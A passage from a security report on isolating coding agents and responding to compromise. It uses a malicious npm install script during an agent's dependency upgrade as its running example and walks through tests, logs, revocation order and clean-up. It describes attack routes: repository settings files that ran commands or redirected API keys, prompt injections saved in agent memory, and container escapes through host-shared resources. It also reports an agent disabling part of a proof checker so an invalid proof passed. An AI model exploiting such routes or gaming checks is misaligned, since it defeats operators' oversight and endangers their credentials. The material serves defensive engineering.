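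For the company in the running example, a microVM from an existing product is enough, with the broker on another machine and a firewall behind it. Airlock would add little, because an escape from the microVM would expose only the company's own sessions, and the broker's tokens are on the other machine. The company would do better to spend its effort on the registry and the destination rules.

Providers that run different customers' agents on the same computers need stronger protections, because a single escape can expose every customer on the host, as the KVM flaw showed. They should use at least microVMs or gVisor and keep credentials off the hosts that run the agents. Airlock's design would suit them once the hardware is available. It would also suit customers who don't want to trust the provider's staff and software, since it's built to protect credentials from the host's operator.

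AI developers that test models for hacking ability have the strongest reason to accept the overhead of isolation, because their agents may look for flaws in the sandbox itself. A 7% delay is a minor drawback in such a test. But better isolation between the agent and its supervisor would not have blocked the route through Artifactory. To block it, OpenAI would have had to give its agents a package service that couldn't reach the internet.

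## How can a design be tested before a compromise and cleaned up after one?

A company can test many assumptions like those OpenAI made about its package service before relying on them. It can run a harmless program in its own sandbox that tries what a malicious install script would try. The program should run as root, since the attacker has root in this threat model.

### Tests for the dependency upgrade

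The first test uses a fake token, a random string that has the format of a real token but grants no access and appears nowhere else. The company gives it to the broker in place of the repository token, starts an upgrade, and searches the sandbox's files, environment variables and memory for it, including in common encodings such as base64. If the search finds the string, the real token would have been there too.

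Each run needs a new string, because a copy left over from an earlier run would confuse the result. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), a study of how agents' defences interact, uses a new string for each run and starts two local servers to catch anything that leaves the sandbox.

The company can also plant fake secrets where the script is certain to find them. *Position* (2026), a paper on keeping agents controllable, describes a workspace containing fake cloud keys, database addresses and a private key. Finding these inside the sandbox proves nothing, so the company should watch for them outside it. If each location has a different fake secret, the one that appears on a test server also shows where the leak began.

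| What the test program does in the sandbox | What should happen |
| --- | --- |
| Searches for the token that the broker holds | It finds only the placeholder |
| Contacts the metadata service, the host and the company's internal machines | The proxy refuses every connection |
| Contacts an outside server without using the proxy | The connection fails |
| Sends the placeholder to a test server that the company has put on the allowlist | The server never receives the token |
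| Sends the placeholder to GitHub in the wrong header | The broker blocks the request |
| Tries to push after the company has stopped the broker | The push fails, and so does every other route to GitHub |

The company should test stopping the broker both before a session and in the middle of one. Ghosh's separate test of this kind showed only that Tracekit Box refuses to start without its signing program. The design also refuses every new connection if the signer stops later, but a connection that was already open needs its own test.

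All but the first of these tests would also pass if the network were broken. Each test that expects a refusal therefore needs a matching request that should succeed, such as downloading an ordinary package from the registry.

The company should test a sandbox's network isolation by trying the connections it is meant to block, because settings and labels can be wrong. *Sandman* (2026) describes a sandbox service for training agents in which all six sandboxes labelled as having no outbound access reached the internet in a live check. The label took effect only with a modified version of the software that created sandboxes. In another check, an unrelated sandbox could run commands inside sandboxes whose outbound traffic was blocked, because nobody had protected them from incoming connections. The company should therefore also try to reach one sandbox from another.

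Asking the agent to make the forbidden request is a poor test because the model may decline, or the harness may block the call before it reaches the sandbox. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* warns that a refusal labelled "sandbox" may not have come from the sandbox. In the system it studies, the harness can even itself carry out a request that the sandbox would block, if the harness's own rules allow it. Log entries can also mislead. For example, the egress proxy in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model, has a mode that records what it would deny while letting everything through. The test server's own record shows whether the data arrived.

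Some of these checks are quick enough to repeat in every session. In *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which also concerns training coding agents, each sandbox tries to reach three cloud metadata addresses as it starts, and the run fails if any of them responds. This catches a configuration mistake made after the last full test.

### What Tracekit Box's evaluation covers

Ghosh's 13 end-to-end checks are a useful model because they use a real microVM, a real signer and real package registries. They run automatically on every code change. In the reported run, on 26 October 2026, all 13 passed in 28.5 seconds, including the time to download the image and start the machine.

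| Area | Checks | What had to happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commands | 4 | An ordinary command runs; two commands that ignore their input still stop on request; the signer refuses a command meant to kill it |
| Workspace | 1 | Tracked files are present, but `.env` and `.git` are not |
| Network | 4 | The microVM has no network card; an unlisted host stays blocked without approval; a permitted package installs; the metadata address is refused |
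| Secrets | 2 | The permitted host receives the real value; a request with the placeholder in another header is blocked |
| Changes and record | 2 | Edits appear in the patch; the approved file reaches the developer's copy and the exported record verifies |

The 15 fuzz targets cover variations that a single check can't. Each tests a property that must hold for any input, such as that the proxy refuses a forbidden address however the guest writes it. Besides the credential leak to another site, the nine findings included a bug that let a response with an unusual status code skip redaction. If a service had repeated the token in such a response, the guest would have seen it. Eight of the nine findings came from the campaign that produced the targets and the ninth came from a later run, which is a good reason to keep fuzzing after the first round of fixes.

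Ghosh ran these tests on Ghosh's own system, and people tend to test for the attacks they thought of while designing. Ghosh also reports that independent reviews before release found similar flaws.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) shows how misleading a clean test record can be. It describes seven versions of a container system for evaluating coding agents. The first three eventually withstood all of their scripted attacks (52, 60 and 98), but separate testers then demonstrated four, four and one high-severity attacks on them. All nine attacks used what the host shared with the container, such as disk space, the model server and steps in which the host handled files the agent had written, rather than breaking out of the container itself. The final version withstood 200 scripted attacks, and the testers found no high- or medium-severity problems. Both the builders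 and the testers were AI agents, so this final result is weaker evidence than the failures, which anyone can reproduce.

For the dependency upgrade, the company should therefore add a test for each flaw it learns of and have someone other than the designer look for new ones, starting wherever the host handles something from the sandbox.

### Why files leaving the sandbox stay untrusted

A file that was harmless in the sandbox can cause harm when a program outside the sandbox opens it. In Nguyen's first version, the host installed the package that the agent had edited, and the installation ran the agent's setup program on the host.

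The three flaws in how Claude Code handled project settings involved the same mistake on developers' computers. Each arose from the assumption that a settings file in a repository only expresses a team's preferences. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes what appear to be the same flaws from the perspective of Check Point, the security company that reported them.

In the first case, a repository's settings could run commands without the separate confirmation that Claude Code normally requested. Anthropic says the commands ran before Claude Code asked the user to trust the folder, but Donenfeld and Vanunu say they ran as soon as the user agreed. In the second, the settings could approve the repository's own tool servers, which started before the user could read the trust question. In the third, the settings could redirect Claude Code's requests, sending the user's API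 key to another server before the user had answered. Anthropic fixed the flaws between August and December 2025. It made the warning clearer in the first case and made Claude Code wait for the user's answer in the other two.

Those fixes help less when the user is likely to say yes without much thought. In the dependency upgrade, the install script could add such a file to the branch `agent/upgrade-42`. A reviewer who checks out the branch and opens it with a coding agent will probably trust the folder because it belongs to the company. NVIDIA's ban on agents changing such files applies even if the user approves the change, partly because the programs these files start often run outside the sandbox.

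Tracekit Box reviews changes file by file before they reach the developer's copy of the repository:

1. The microVM stops, and Tracekit Box collects the changes to the workspace as a patch. Nothing else comes back.
2. A strict parser reads the patch and compares its reading with git's. A patch that the two read differently could hide a change from review, and fuzzing found one such case.
3. Git builds the new files in a temporary folder, without the user's settings, so none of the user's hooks or filters can run on them.
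4. Tracekit Box rejects changes to sensitive files unless the operator has explicitly allowed them. The list includes build definitions, git's own settings, editor tasks and credential files.
5. The signer decides on each file. If it refuses one, Tracekit Box writes none of them.
6. Tracekit Box checks that the developer's copy hasn't changed in the meantime, then writes the files itself and never follows a link to another folder.

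If a write fails halfway, Tracekit Box reports which files it has written but doesn't undo those changes. The list of sensitive files in Ghosh's paper includes VS Code's task file but not `.claude/settings.json`, so a company that uses Claude Code should add it.

No such list can cover every file that runs. The upgrade has to change `package.json`, which can also define install scripts. The signer's rules don't establish whether new code is malicious. A fresh test run elsewhere helps only if the branch can't change the test. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) reports a mathematics task in which the agent's submission switched off part of the proof checker. A separate, isolated program rebuilt the project from scratch and still accepted the invalid proof. The company should therefore run its own copy of the tests and their configuration on the agent's code.

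### What can outlast the session

Destroying the microVM at minute 30 removes the malicious script only if nothing the script changed carries over into another session. Developers usually want some things to carry over. *SideKernel* (2026), which scores microVM sandboxes on usability, passes a sandbox if the agent's state, configuration and installed packages persist. All five products it scored on this passed.

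Anthropic warns that a prompt injection saved in an agent's product memory, standing instructions or, for a scheduled agent, state folder loads again whenever the agent starts. A note such as "this project's tests need network access" may look harmless to a reviewer but lead every later session to ask for a looser policy. If the company records which session wrote each note, it can delete every note that a compromised session added.

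If sessions share a cache, a package altered in one session can reach the next. The company can avoid this by filling the cache from a process that runs no package code and giving the sandboxes read-only access. A snapshot that a service takes after minute 5 may contain the running script, so the service should take reusable snapshots before any outside code runs.

Cleaning a used sandbox is harder than replacing it. *Sandman* warns that git's reset and clean commands don't restore the whole environment. Before reusing a sandbox for grading, its service also compares installed packages, home directories, running processes and other state with a baseline, then restores or deletes the sandbox. It can't detect changes outside that baseline, and a script with root could interfere with a check that runs beside it. These limits may be acceptable when a company repeatedly grades its own tasks, but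 after a suspected compromise it should start again from a clean image.

Removing the malicious package isn't enough. Akamai, a network security company, reports that a 2026 version of the Shai-Hulud worm stored itself in Claude Code hooks and VS Code tasks, which remain after the package is uninstalled. According to the technology outlet VentureBeat, these files are in the project's own folders, so they could be copied along with the agent's branch.

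### What logs outside the sandbox show

The proxy and broker should keep their logs where the sandbox can't change them, and attribute each request to a session. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one way to do this, in which every outgoing connection carries its sandbox's identity to a shared service that logs the requests. Airlock protects its log even from the host.

The signed record in Ghosh's published demonstration shows 7 commands, 39 connections, one connection held for approval and two refusals. It also shows one use of the GitHub token, with the token's name and destination but not its value. The proxy can also log paths and sizes where it decrypts traffic.

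A proxy log doesn't record what happens inside the microVM. If the install script reads the registry token from `.npmrc`, the read doesn't appear in the log because nothing crosses the boundary. After a compromise, the company therefore has to assume that the script read every credential it could have read. The log may also show nothing unusual when data leaves through permitted requests, as in the Files API case.

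Records kept outside the sandbox are still much better evidence than the agent's own transcript. When Zheng and colleagues tested ways to detect agents cheating on benchmarks, evidence from the surrounding infrastructure gave the right answer 96% of the time, compared with 36% for a detector that used only transcripts. Transcripts have the same weakness for detecting credential theft, which the study didn't test, because a program started by `npm install` needn't print anything.

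Without logs, operators may never be able to tell whether a weakness was exploited. The operators of *Sandman* found that other programs could run commands in their sandboxes, but they couldn't establish whether anybody had done this because they had kept no request logs.

Isolation also hides activity inside the guest from a company's security software, because Cowork's virtual machine appears as a single opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards but acknowledges that these don't replace live monitoring. A company can't rely solely on a monitor inside the guest, but for a later version Ghosh suggests comparing the monitor's reports with what crossed the boundary and investigating any mismatch.

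The refused requests should trigger an immediate alert. An agent upgrading a dependency doesn't need the payroll repository, so one request for it is stronger evidence of a compromise than hundreds of ordinary downloads.

### The order of response

Suppose the broker refuses a request for `example/payroll` at minute 12 of the upgrade, and the company responds at once. The repository token is in the broker, but the company had left a one-hour registry token in the sandbox, where the script could read it from minute 5.

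**The company should cut the session's network access.** The proxy has to close open connections as well as refuse new ones. *Avalon-M1* describes a proxy that does both when an operator changes a sandbox's policy, and only then confirms the change. In Tracekit Box, a direct stop command closes everything immediately, but a hold that the operator places through the signer can take about 15 seconds to work, which allows two or three more requests at a rate of 10 a minute. The company should also pause the microVM to stop the script and preserve the VM's memory for investigators.

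**The company should revoke every credential the session could read or use**, but only after pausing the microVM, because some malware does damage when a token is revoked. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, a software company's account of its own response to the worm, describes a background program that checked every 60 seconds whether a stolen token still worked. If the token had been revoked, the program would have deleted the developer's home directory. For a similar npm campaign, SANS, a security training organisation, advises isolating and cleaning a machine before revoking any token. Cleaning a laptop first may give the thief more time to use a copied token. A paused microVM can't delete anything, so the company can revoke the credentials within seconds.

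**The company should look for credentials created during the session.** A new deploy key, access token or webhook would keep working after the company revokes the token that created it. The company should search the services' own records, because the script's author could have used a copied token without going through the proxy. It should also check whether the agent's branch started a build, and replace any secrets that build could read.

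The company should copy the logs from the proxy, broker, harness and outside services before they are automatically deleted. A copy of the guest's disk and memory may also help investigators, but it contains hostile code and possibly working tokens, so it needs to be handled as carefully as the sandbox was.

**The company should discard the sandbox**, along with any snapshots, cache entries and memory notes that the session produced after minute 5. It should then confirm that the sandbox is gone. In one *Sandman* stress test, 5,904 sandboxes outlived the programs that had requested them and disappeared only in a final clean-up. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines after the July attack, as well as removing the attacker's access, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

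For a routine upgrade, deleting the agent's output branch, `agent/upgrade-42`, and starting again with a different version of the package usually takes less work than proving that the branch is clean. If somebody has already merged it, the company has to review the merged code and anything built from it.

The first three steps differ for the two tokens:

| Step | Registry token, copied from the sandbox | Repository token, used through the broker |
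| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut network access at minute 12 | A copy that has already left still works | The script can't use the token any more |
| Revoke | Urgent, because only this stops the thief | A precaution in case the broker leaked the token |
| Look for new credentials | Check all use from minute 5 until revocation, from any machine | Check at most 70 requests in the broker's log, then GitHub's records |

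The model API key stayed with the harness, outside the sandbox, so the company needs to replace it only if it suspects the harness was compromised too.

Some of the damage may be permanent. *Parallax* (2026) describes a design that saves a copy of local data before an agent changes it, but says that actions on outside systems may not be reversible. Revoking the repository token won't recover source code that the script has already sent out. The company can still limit further harm by searching the registry's log for every other session and laptop that downloaded the malicious version, since each needs the same response.
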